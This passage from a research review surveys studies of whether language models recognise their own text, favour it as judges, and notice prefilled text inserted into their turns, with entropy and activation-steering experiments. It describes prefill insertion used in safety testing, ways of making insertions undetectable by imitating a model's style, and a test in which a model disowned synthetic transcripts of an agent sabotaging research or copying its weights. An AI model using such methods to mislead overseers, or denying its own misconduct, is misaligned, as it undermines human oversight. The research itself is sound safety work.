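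The comparison with a blank agent is another matter. The identical-state argument gives no hint of the size of

$$Y(p, h_d) - Y(p, \varnothing)$$

which is the effect of the history on an agent with persona *p*. Six weeks of fraud reports and refusals might make a refund agent much stricter or hardly change it. When *p* is the donor's own persona, this difference measures what the record does without any added mismatch of authorship, which a transplant between different models cannot offer.

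The researcher can also edit the record so that one version says the agent refused a claim and another says a supervisor did, with the customer, evidence and outcome unchanged. If the first version made later refusals more likely than the second, attributing the choice to the agent would have an effect separate from the facts of the case. Both versions could go to agents that had never handled a claim, because with frozen weights, having handled claims would not change how an agent responds to the record.

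Keeping the recipient's own persona prompt makes a further test possible. The relevant quantity is how much more the history changes behavior under the donor's persona than under the recipient's:

$$\big[Y(p_d, h_d) - Y(p_d, \varnothing)\big] - \big[Y(p_r, h_d) - Y(p_r, \varnothing)\big]$$

The value should be positive if the recipient's persona prompt made the notes read as foreign and the agent discounted them. But a persona prompt that calls for leniency could also weaken the effect of the fraud reports by contradicting them, whoever wrote the notes. Rewording the notes in the recipient's style while keeping the same events would help distinguish the two explanations, since only the first predicts that the gap would shrink.

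A persona prompt does not always keep an agent from being influenced by another agent's history. In one live test by Alisch and colleagues, agents kept their own prompts but exchanged memories and conversations, and in every turn they narrated their actions more like the donor than like their former selves.

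## Whether models recognize text they have written

A recipient can discount a donor's memories because another agent wrote them only if its processing distinguishes other agents' text from its own. Researchers first tested for this by asking models which texts they had written, and in 2024 two groups reached opposite conclusions.

### The disagreement of 2024

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could recognize their own summaries of news articles. Each model had to pick its own summary from a pair in which the other was by another model or a person. GPT-4 was right 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. All three models did best when the other summary was by a person. When shown a single summary, only GPT-4 could tell with any accuracy whether it was the author,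 and it seldom said it was, even for summaries it had written.

When asked which summary was better, the models tended to choose their own. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles raised their accuracy at recognizing their own summaries above 90 percent, and the trained versions that were better at recognizing their own summaries also tended to prefer them more strongly. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favor their own text because they recognize it, but noted that the correlation could not prove this.

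Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) based the test in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* on bank security questions. Ten models wrote questions whose answers should help them identify themselves, such as a request to invent an entity and give it three unique powers. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each tried to pick out its own answer from two, three or five. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 percent of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30 percent of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent, so GPT-3.5 was regularly mistaking Opus's answer for its own. The models ranked one another in much the same way when asked which answer they preferred, so Davidson and colleagues concluded that they were picking the best answer, whoever had written it.

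The results conflict less than the conclusions. GPT-4 was also the strongest model in the summary experiment, and Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of the two stronger models. A model that identifies the better text as its own would produce this pattern without recognizing its own writing.

Length can mislead in the same way. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that their model often wrote longer texts than the alternatives and used length as a clue. After they trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could barely tell its own writing from that of other chat models, though it could still tell it from human writing. The base version, which had no chat training, could not tell its own writing from human writing either.

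The study also measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is to a model, token by token. The model's own texts had much lower perplexity than the human ones, so perplexity was a good clue to authorship. But the model's answers about authorship hardly correlated with perplexity, and in most cases it would have done better by relying on it. A model's answers about authorship can therefore fail to reflect a difference that is present in its own probabilities.

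### Later tests

In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then judged all ten models' texts one at a time. In the first task, it answered yes or no when asked whether it had written the text. Since only one text in ten was its own, a model that always said no would be right 90 percent of the time. The models' accuracy averaged 82.1 percent on the short texts and 72.3 percent on the long ones.

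A score below 90 percent doesn't rule out recognition, because a model that can recognize its own text but says yes too readily will also score below that. But the models that often said yes were mostly claiming texts by others. GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of the samples. In the second task, each model had to pick the author from a list of all ten, and was right 10 to 11 percent of the time, about as often as by chance. On the long texts, 97.7 percent of the guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40 percent of those texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves.

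Some of the denials seem to come from caution. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty would be unwise. A recipient might deny writing a donor's notes for the same reason, in which case it would also deny writing its own.

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to how each study asked the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. Models did better when they could compare two texts than when they saw only one, and better when the texts were in the user's message than in the model's own earlier turns. Quality again influenced the answers. The gap between the reader's and writer's ratings, which were based on people's votes between models, explained roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in the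 reader's accuracy. Models often scored below chance against stronger writers, as GPT-3.5 had against Opus.

Text quality did not fully explain the results. When the user's message contained two texts, estimated accuracy against an equally rated writer was clearly above chance for 17 of 23 readers. When a single text appeared in the model's own turn, every such estimate was within five percentage points of chance. This single-text format is the closest to a transplant of raw transcripts, where the donor's replies appear in the recipient's own turns and the recipient has no text of its own to compare them with.

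The newest models know far more about style. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, collected stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 companies. They showed five models one text at a time, without a list of candidates, and asked which model had written it. This table gives the share of texts that four of the readers traced to the right company:

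| Reader | Anthropic's texts | OpenAI's texts | Google's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 95.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.7% | 100% | 94.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 68.2% | 82.7% | 32.1% |

The readers identified which company's model had written a text more accurately than models did in 2025, when performance was near chance, but they showed no special access to their own writing. The first three readers did slightly worse on texts from their own company than on the others. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on OpenAI's texts, but it answered OpenAI or Anthropic for nearly every text. The readers explained their answers by citing habits that any attentive outsider could learn, such as GPT leaving out the comma before "and" in a list and Claude putting spaces around its dashes.

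Naming the exact model was much harder. Fable 5.2 correctly named the model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company. It also attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to Claude. A recipient of this generation could probably tell that a long, polished document came from another large company's model, but not that it came from another model from its own company. Most of the texts were many hundreds of words long, and a short memory note about a refund contains far fewer clues.

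### Recognition without a report

All these tests depend on what a model says. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked at its probabilities instead. Their measure is output entropy, the uncertainty in a model's prediction of the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token *v*, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one token has probability 1 and about 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5.

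For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, equivalent to a choice among nearly six equally likely tokens. But web pages differ from chat replies in genre and formatting as well as authorship, so this comparison is weak evidence of recognition.

In a better test, Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models from different families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi) answer the same twenty prompts. They then placed all five sets of answers in each model's own turn, as if it had written them, and recorded its average entropy on each set. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's answers were simply more predictable than the rest, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

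Llama's advantage on its own text was largest when the answers were in the model's own turn, but it also appeared when they were placed in the user's turn or had no chat formatting. The base version of Llama showed no advantage on the same texts, so the advantage comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

#### Size and training

The gap grew with model size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. Researchers who run a transplant on a small model may therefore miss an effect that would appear in a larger one.

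To find out when the gap arises, Asvin G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released copies from several stages of training. At each stage, they compared the model's entropy on its own text with its entropy on texts by the five models above.

| Stage, in order | Own text in the model's own turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No gap | No gap |
| Training on example replies | Lower entropy than on others' text | Higher entropy than on others' text |
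| Training on preferred and rejected replies | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

The gap appears surprisingly early. In the first two training stages after the base model, the model learns from prepared replies rather than text it has just generated, so it doesn't need practice on its own output to treat that output differently. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's replies may make the model more confident in that role, and that this confidence then reinforces itself, but they don't have a complete explanation.

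The middle column is most relevant to transcripts that a researcher loads as the recipient's own turns. The condition in the last column is closer to notes that arrive through a tool, although the experiment did not include tool results.

#### Persona

Donor and recipient may share a model and differ only in their persona prompts, so it matters whether persona also affects entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey told all five models to act as a pirate, then as a scientist. With either shared persona, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text.

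The next experiment used only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and varied its persona. The model wrote text under eight personas and read each text under all eight. Entropy was lower when the writing and reading personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. The effect was much weaker in the base version of the model.

This is the closest measurement to a transplant between personas on a single model. A brash refund agent reading a cautious agent's notes would probably have higher entropy than the cautious agent rereading them, even though both run on the same weights. When donor and recipient share a persona, model and context, the identical-state argument still applies, and their entropy is equal.

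A model's own text does not always lead to low entropy either, because context matters. Another experiment took the first few words of Llama's replies to specific requests, such as one about hockey, and had Llama continue them after a vaguer request, such as "think of a sport." This raised the entropy of the continuation in all eight subject areas tested. The model appears to select a topic before it starts to reply, and an opening on another topic conflicts with that choice. Moving a donor's replies into a different conversation could raise entropy in the same way.

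### How surprise changes entropy

A model doesn't need a concept of itself to produce this gap. It could respond to how surprising each incoming token is. The surprise of a token *w* is

$$S = -\log p(w)$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability the model had given to that token. When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy, so its own text is on average exactly as surprising as it expects. Another model's text will usually contain more tokens that it considered unlikely.

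Asvin G. and Lindsey tested the effect one token at a time. They fixed a context, added a single token that the model had ranked as more or less likely, and measured the entropy $H'$ of its next prediction. A straight line fitted the results fairly well:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The left side is the relative change in entropy. On the right, *a* is the model's sensitivity to surprise beyond what it expected, and β is the change when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. The sensitivity was similar for the base model on web text, the chat model on web text and the chat model in a chat. But β was near zero on web text and strongly negative in a chat.

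This example uses invented values of *a* = 0.2 and, in a chat, β = −0.3. If the entropy starts at 1 nat, a token with a surprise of 1 nat lowers it to 0.7, although the token was no more predictable than expected. A token with a surprise of 3 nats instead raises it to 1.1. In a chat, ordinary tokens therefore make the model steadily more certain, and foreign wording repeatedly interrupts this.

The researchers also found an internal signal that tracked surprise and altered it directly. The entropy rose when they increased the signal and fell when they decreased it, which is good evidence that surprise is a cause and not just a correlate, though there may be other causes. When the same model read the same kind of chat, it represented entropy and surprise in almost unrelated internal directions depending on whether the replies were its own or another model's. How the model distinguishes the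 two kinds of text is unknown.

*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) also finds traces of authorship inside models. Its classifier reads a model's internal activity to decide whether the model wrote a text, and it worked about equally well at almost any layer after the first. This shows that the information is present, though the model may never use it.

The entropy experiments used simple questions as prompts and models well behind the frontier, and some used only one model. An agent's context mixes its own words with search results, files and messages from others, and Asvin G. and Lindsey say they do not know how the effect behaves in such mixed contexts.

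### Is self-preference a sign of recognition?

A model that favors its own text when acting as a judge has not necessarily recognized it. Other explanations are simpler, and researchers have tested several of them.

#### Familiar wording

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations in which people had chosen between two models' replies. They measured how much more often a judge model agreed with people when people preferred the judge's own reply than when they preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed 94.5 percent of the time in the first case and 42.5 percent in the second, a bias of 0.52. Three of the eight judges had a negative bias, meaning they undervalued their own replies.

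Perplexities were available for six of the judges. Most of these favored low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, and to about the same degree whether or not one of the replies was their own. On this explanation, a judge favors its own replies because their wording is the most familiar to it. A weakness is that GPT-4, which had the largest bias, was not among the six. Later tests on Llama models found the same preference for low perplexity but could not check whether it explained a bias towards the models' own replies.

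If the explanation holds for memories, a recipient could favor familiar notes without recognizing who wrote them. The donor's wording would still confound the comparison, even though the recipient would have no recognition of the author to report.

#### Quality and style

A good model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examined tasks with checkable answers, such as programming. According to Żatuchin's summary in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), when strong judges preferred their own answers, those answers were usually right. A recipient that gives less weight to a donor's notes might likewise be reacting to real mistakes in them.

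*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference against reliable reference judgments and found that rewriting both answers into a single style reduced the bias by a third to a half. Style therefore accounts for a substantial part of the bias. The rest could come from the content of the answers, such as which points a model chooses to include, and rewriting a donor's notes would not change those choices.

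#### The search for an own-model premium

Żatuchin's own contribution is a reanalysis of an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models had each described the same products, research papers and films. Each of the five then chose between a model's description and a human one. Żatuchin modeled the share of choices in which selector *j* took the text by generator *i*:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i = j] + e_{ij}$$

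The term $a_i$ is how attractive generator $i$'s text is to all selectors, and $b_j$ is how strongly selector $j$ favors model-written text in general. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference a model has for its own text. γ equals the average share when models judge their own text minus the average share when they judge another model's. With only two models, this is the same calculation as swapping two agents' histories in both directions.

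Over all three datasets the premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of assigning each generator a selector as its own, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large. The analysis had a 97 percent chance of detecting a premium of five points, so a large one is unlikely, but it could easily have missed one of two or three points. The selectors' shared taste had a far larger effect. Every selector chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77 and 95 percent of the time, whereas people did so 36 percent of the time.

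The result makes it harder to assume that models generally treat their own prose as special, though the five models date from 2024 or earlier and choosing a product is not the same as relying on a memory. Żatuchin also cites Yang and colleagues, who tested twenty judges on answers of equal quality and found that eight favored their own answers and nine favored those of others. The direction of any error in a transplant could therefore depend on the model.

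In an older experiment, Tan and colleagues did find a sizable extra preference, about 15 points, for a model's own text. They had four models answer questions using two passages, one from a search and one written by a model. But a passage that a model writes from its own knowledge also repeats what it already believes, so the model may favor it because it agrees with the content. A donor's notes likewise contain its conclusions as well as its phrasing, so a recipient that resists them may be disagreeing with the conclusions.

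Models can also favor text written by other models in their family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never scored their own answers, yet they favored answers from other models in their family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Choosing a donor from the recipient's family might therefore reduce the effect of authorship, but it could also make the recipient defer to notes it would otherwise treat neutrally.

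#### Trained recognition and assigned identity

Recognition could still cause self-preference, as originally hypothesized. St. Amand and colleagues trained models to recognize their own text and then had them rank answers from several models. GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by as much as 0.76 places on average and Qwen 3.0 30B by up to 0.45, though Llama 3.1 8B mostly moved its own down. When the researchers instead trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own, it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places, so its preference followed the text it had learned to claim. This is better evidence of causation than the 2024 correlation, but the models were trained to recognize text, and an ordinary recipient may recognize much less.

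A name can affect a model's answers even when there is no text to recognize. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to assign the names "GPT" and "Claude" to pleasant and unpleasant words. On the public website, it favored GPT in 90 percent of its answers. Through the developer interface, where nothing told the model what it was, it did so in 51 percent. That rose to 91 percent when the instructions identified the model as ChatGPT and fell below 1 percent when they identified it as Claude. The preference followed the identity in the prompt rather than the weights. A donor's name left in a memory file could therefore affect the recipient even if the donor's prose did not, though word associations are very different from decisions about refunds.

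### A recipient that reports nothing unusual

Asking the recipient of a transplant whether it wrote the memories would be a weak safeguard, whichever answer it gave. Some models deny writing nearly any text they are shown, others claim text freely, and many base their answers on the text's quality. Even an honest, careful answer might not reflect how the model had processed the text. Ackerman and Panickssery's model did not use a clue in its own probabilities, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found that explicit reports of inserted text use a different internal mechanism from the response to surprise.

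A recipient may therefore process foreign memories differently while denying that it notices anything. For example, the brash refund agent might call the cautious agent's notes its own but still make less certain predictions than the donor, and a questionnaire would not reveal this. An agent could also disown notes out of caution but use them exactly as it would use its own.

It isn't known whether this silent difference changes how much weight the recipient gives the memories. Higher entropy means that the model is less sure of its next words, which doesn't imply that it trusts the memories less. If the uncertainty carries over into the recipient's decisions, the most direct effect would be that its repeated runs vary more than the donor's, even when the average decision is the same.

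## Whether models notice text inserted into their own turns

A recipient that gets a donor's transcript as its own conversation history may be able to tell that the replies in it are prefills, meaning text inserted into its turns. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability prefill awareness and measures it in two ways. Detection means that the model, when asked, says earlier text was inserted. Resistance means that the model departs from the course the inserted text set, whether or not it reports the insertion. Resistance is what would change a recipient's scores, but asking the recipient about its history can reveal only detection.

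### A test with trivial preferences

Safety researchers often use prefills, for instance writing the start of a harmful reply for a model to see whether it continues. A model that stops may have noticed the inserted text, or it may only be refusing the harmful content. Wang and colleagues therefore used preferences too minor for safety training to matter much, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games.

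GPT-5 wrote 3,000 such questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Each question had seven rephrasings, and a question counted for a model only if the model chose the same option all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 346 and 673 for each of seven other models. The researchers then inserted text that favored one option, in one of three places:

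- In the model's reasoning, as an opening that breaks off mid-sentence and that the model continues before it answers.
- In the answer itself, as its first 25 or so words, also broken off mid-sentence.
- In an earlier turn, as a complete reply, after which the user asks for one final answer.

Some insertions argued for the model's usual choice and others against it. In the main results, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, in a separate conversation where the researchers asked it to argue for the option they wanted. The text was therefore off-policy even though it came from the same weights.

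After each reply, the researchers asked whether any of the model's earlier content had come from someone else. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" at once, without reasoning. A model that always says "not me" would catch every insertion, so the score also counts genuine text:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\text{share of insertions flagged} + \text{share of genuine text accepted}\big)$$

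A model that guesses or always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6 percent when the inserted reasoning argued against its preference. This score averages its accuracy on genuine text, which was 100 percent, and on insertions, which was about 35 percent. A passage it flagged was therefore reliably an insertion, but a passage it accepted as its own could also be one. It resisted 48.6 percent of these insertions, for example by continuing a passage in praise of blockbusters but then choosing indie games.

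Four of the eight models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) flagged almost nothing but still resisted some of the insertions.

### Detection and resistance come apart

Across all models, places and directions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. Even within Opus 4.5, the two disagreed in about a third of the trials or more:

| Where the opposing text stood | Flagged it but went along | Resisted it without flagging it |
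|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Where the text is inserted matters, perhaps because a half-finished sentence in favor of blockbusters is hard to reverse, whereas a new question from the user lets the model start afresh. Transplanted transcripts are most like the case in the last row, where Opus 4.5 flagged only 9 percent of the insertions but resisted about a third. In just over half of the cases where it resisted, it gave its usual answer without mentioning the inserted one.

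The gap widened when the researchers repeated the test with 331 higher-stakes questions on ethics and on attitudes such as seeking power. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7 to 86.8 percent, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2 to 52.7 percent, close to chance. The model almost never disowned the inserted text, and it sometimes took the blame for it. In one reply, it reversed a false judgment that waking a niece for school was wrong and said its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree."

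A recipient might treat a donor's decisions in the same way. If it reads that it refused a customer and finds the refusal harsh, it could take this as its own mistake and correct for it. It would then move away from the history while still accepting it as its own. In the earlier equation for the naive estimate, this would appear as a low weight *w*, even though the recipient had not recognized that the donor wrote the text.

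### Wording drives detection and disagreement drives resistance

To separate the effect of wording from that of the opinion expressed, Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the inserted texts while keeping the arguments, the position and roughly the same length. They then estimated how much foreign wording and an opposing position each changed the odds of detection and of resistance. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 4.7 would raise a 10 percent chance to about 34 percent.

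| Model | Detection: foreign wording | Detection: opposing position | Resistance: foreign wording | Resistance: opposing position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

In the three Claude models, detection depended far more on foreign wording than on position, but in Gemini 3 Flash it depended on position and not at all on wording. For resistance, position mattered most in all eight models, including the four not shown here. The 1.6 for Opus 4.5 probably overstates the role of wording, because a second analysis that allowed for differences between questions found almost no effect.

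The importance of the position suggests that much of the resistance doesn't come from awareness of authorship. A model that likes indie games may return to them even if it believes it praised blockbusters a moment ago. In a further test, Opus 4.5 resisted more on questions where its preference was more consistent, but it didn't detect the inserted text more often.

#### Imitation and exaggeration

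If models detect insertions by their wording, they should detect fewer when the wording is closer to their own. To test this, the researchers showed each model five of its own ordinary replies before it wrote the texts for insertion. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34 to 6 percent for text inserted into its reasoning, from 35 percent to zero for text at the start of an answer, and from 9 percent to zero for text in an earlier turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate for reasoning fell from 89 to 4 percent. Resistance also fell in the Claude models, but by less.

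The drop is notable because the same model wrote the texts in both conditions. A model evidently writes differently when asked to argue for a position than when answering a question, and Opus 4.5 could sometimes detect the difference. A different persona prompt might similarly make a donor's text detectable.

Some exaggerated styles made insertions easier to notice. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the insertions as pirate speech, as shouting in capitals and as the cute baby talk of some internet forums. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1 percent of the shouted texts but 95.7 percent of those in baby talk. A model that scores at chance on ordinary text may therefore still be able to detect insertions if the wording is strange enough. DeepSeek V3 flagged only 7.5 percent of the baby talk and none of the pirate speech or shouting.

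#### The question matters too

Detection also depends on how the researchers ask. In the standard question, they mentioned that someone might have inserted text. When they asked only whether the model had written every word in its earlier turns, Opus 4.5's accuracy fell in every condition. Letting the model reason before answering raised its accuracy on opposing text in its reasoning from 72 percent in that comparison to 96 percent. The 67.6 percent figure is therefore closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to an upper one.

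When the system prompt warned Opus 4.5 that some of its text might not be its own, the model detected 24 to 28 percentage points more of the opposing insertions and resisted 17 to 45 points more. But it also became more suspicious of genuine text. When the earlier turn was genuine, it departed from its own answer in 12 percent of conversations, up from 1 percent without the warning. Telling a recipient that its history may come from elsewhere could therefore change how it treats even a history it wrote itself.

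### Misleading cues

Opus 4.5 gave reasons in 2,322 cases where it detected an insertion, and another model sorted the reasons by type. For text inserted into reasoning, 97 percent of the explanations mentioned an odd structure, usually the visible tag that marked the reasoning. The tag was partly a product of the test, because Anthropic's interface does not allow prefills in the model's real hidden reasoning, so the researchers had to imitate that reasoning in the visible reply. Wording was the most common reason for the other insertions, at 77 percent for the start of an answer and 69 percent for an earlier turn. Opus 4.5 also cited claims it would not normally make, such as having tasted a snack, and contradictions between one answer and the next.

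These explanations may not describe what led to the verdict. When the insertions imitated the model's ordinary replies, detection nearly disappeared, even though the tag was still there. The model may have based its verdict on some other cue and then cited the tag as a plausible reason.

Longer records of agents' work contain many more possible cues. Wang and colleagues had six models fix software bugs, carry out simulated office tasks and chat with users, then asked each model whether it had produced a given transcript. This table gives the balanced accuracy of four of them with one version of the question:

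| Model | Software bugs | Simulated agent tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 49.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 52.6% | 49.5% |

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 succeeded in opposite settings, though a general sense of authorship should have worked in all three. How the question was asked mattered as much as the setting. Opus 4.6's accuracy on software bugs rose from 54.3 to 86.3 percent when the question explained how prefills work and what signs to look for.

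Success was one misleading cue for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the bug fix had worked. Gemini claimed one transcript by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered "the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly all the software transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. A recipient that judged authorship as Gemini did might accept the donor's good decisions as its own and disregard the bad ones, which would most distort the effect of a history of failures.

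The researchers at first missed another cue. Their testing software, Inspect, had saved an identifier with each of GPT-5.2's messages, and when it reloaded the messages for another model, it sometimes added the identifier to the text as a tag. The model could read the tag, but Inspect's viewer did not show it. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the messages were not its own. Removing them shifted its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats and by a smaller amount in the opposite direction on software tasks.

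A memory transplant saves text from one agent and loads it into another, which could leave traces of the copying in the text. The donor's own session would contain no such traces if it simply continued. An agent that seems to react to authorship could therefore be reacting to the copying, which is another reason to compare the raw text each agent receives.

Denials of misconduct are particularly hard to interpret. The researchers also gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent sabotages research, copies its own weights or does something similar. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88 percent of them. But the researchers had no genuine examples of such conduct by Opus 4.5, so they could not measure how often it would give the same answer about its own misconduct. The model may have recognized that the transcripts were not its own, or it may deny any serious wrongdoing it finds in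 its history.

### Noticing without saying so

Differences between transcripts make models hard to compare, so Wang and colleagues also ran a test in which every model read the same conversations. They took 198 conversations from public collections and made 14 versions of each, for 2,772 items. In most versions, text from another source replaced one of the assistant's turns. None of the tested models had written the original turns, so the test measures whether a model notices a turn that does not fit the others and is weak evidence of whether it recognizes its own writing. The test is somewhat relevant to transplants in which a researcher adds the donor's turns to the recipient's existing history.

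Each of the 14 models rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that a given turn came from a different source. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen replaced turn gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original one, and guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, 0.80, and GPT-5.2 reached 0.66. GPT-4.1 Mini scored only 0.34, which means it usually rated replaced turns lower than original ones. Which model had written the replacement made little difference.

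A model could notice that a turn was foreign without knowing which part of it was. Opus 4.6 ranked 13th of the 14 models at picking out the inserted sentences. In one conversation about local crime, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a fully replaced turn an 85 percent chance of being foreign but marked only one of its thirteen sentences as foreign. If a recipient reacts to a long memory file in the same way, asking it which entries seem foreign could be a poor measure of what it noticed.

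When the user only asked for more help with the task, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned tampering, each in fewer than 1 percent of its replies. Models were about as willing to continue after a replaced turn as after an original one. In the conversation about crime, Sonnet 4 continued in the formal, list-heavy style of the turn it had rated as probably foreign. A recipient's failure to comment on its history is therefore almost no evidence that it didn't notice a change.

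Smaller open models have done worse at detection. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found that none of ten open-weight models reliably recognized harmful replies that a prefill had caused, and that their answers depended heavily on how the question was framed.

The models in these studies are several generations behind the best current ones, which may well notice more. The newest models are much better at identifying an author's company from style, which was the main cue for the Claude models that Wang and colleagues tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. But susceptibility reflects a failure to resist more than a failure to notice, and the two were only weakly related in earlier models, so this result gives little indication of what Sonnet 5 would notice.

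### How a model might tell

According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), models could detect an insertion in at least two ways. A model could reread the conversation, work out what it would probably have said, and compare this with what is there. Or it could check its activations, the internal values it computed while reading the text before the insertion, for a trace of what it had been about to say. It could also combine the two.

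#### Planting an intention

Lindsey tested whether models notice words inserted into their own turns. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread," as its answer. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 usually replied that it was an accident.

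Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations while it was reading the sentence, before the filled-in answer. One can find such a pattern by recording the model's activations when it is about to discuss bread and subtracting its average activations for many other words. The visible text was the same, but the model now often accepted "bread" as intended, and even made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

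The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls:

- Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so a disturbance alone was not enough.
- Adding the right pattern after the answer, during the question about intent, did not work either. It had to be there before the answer.
- Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure that the pattern had not simply replaced what the model was reading.

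These results favor the second explanation, because a model that relied only on the visible text would have given the same answer both times. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models. It also peaked in a different layer from the one that worked best in Lindsey's other tests of introspection, so detecting prefills may rely on a separate, possibly narrow mechanism. A single random word is also a much cruder insertion than a donor's well-written reply.

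#### Swapping the stored request

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for the same comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using the keys and values the model stores for text it has processed. They paired open requests, such as "think of a food," with specific ones, such as a request to describe haggis. The system prompt told the model to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

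In one version, the model chose a food freely and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then replaced the stored values for the user's open request with those from the request about haggis and left the answer unchanged. The model now wrongly reported a prefill. The swap had this effect in all eight subject areas at some point in the reply, though the most effective point varied.

The reverse also worked. When the researchers made the model begin its answer to the open request with "Haggis is," it reported a prefill. When they swapped in the stored values from the haggis request, the answer matched the request again and the model stopped reporting a prefill. They tested this in the five areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, the model's probability of reporting a prefill was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, it was below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16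 in the fifth.

The swap changed the model's verdict even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when it has to report, rather than continuously tracking who wrote what. The researchers also split the swap's effect into a part along the internal directions that track surprise and entropy, and the remainder. Only the remainder changed the verdict, so the mechanism differs from the entropy-based recognition described earlier.

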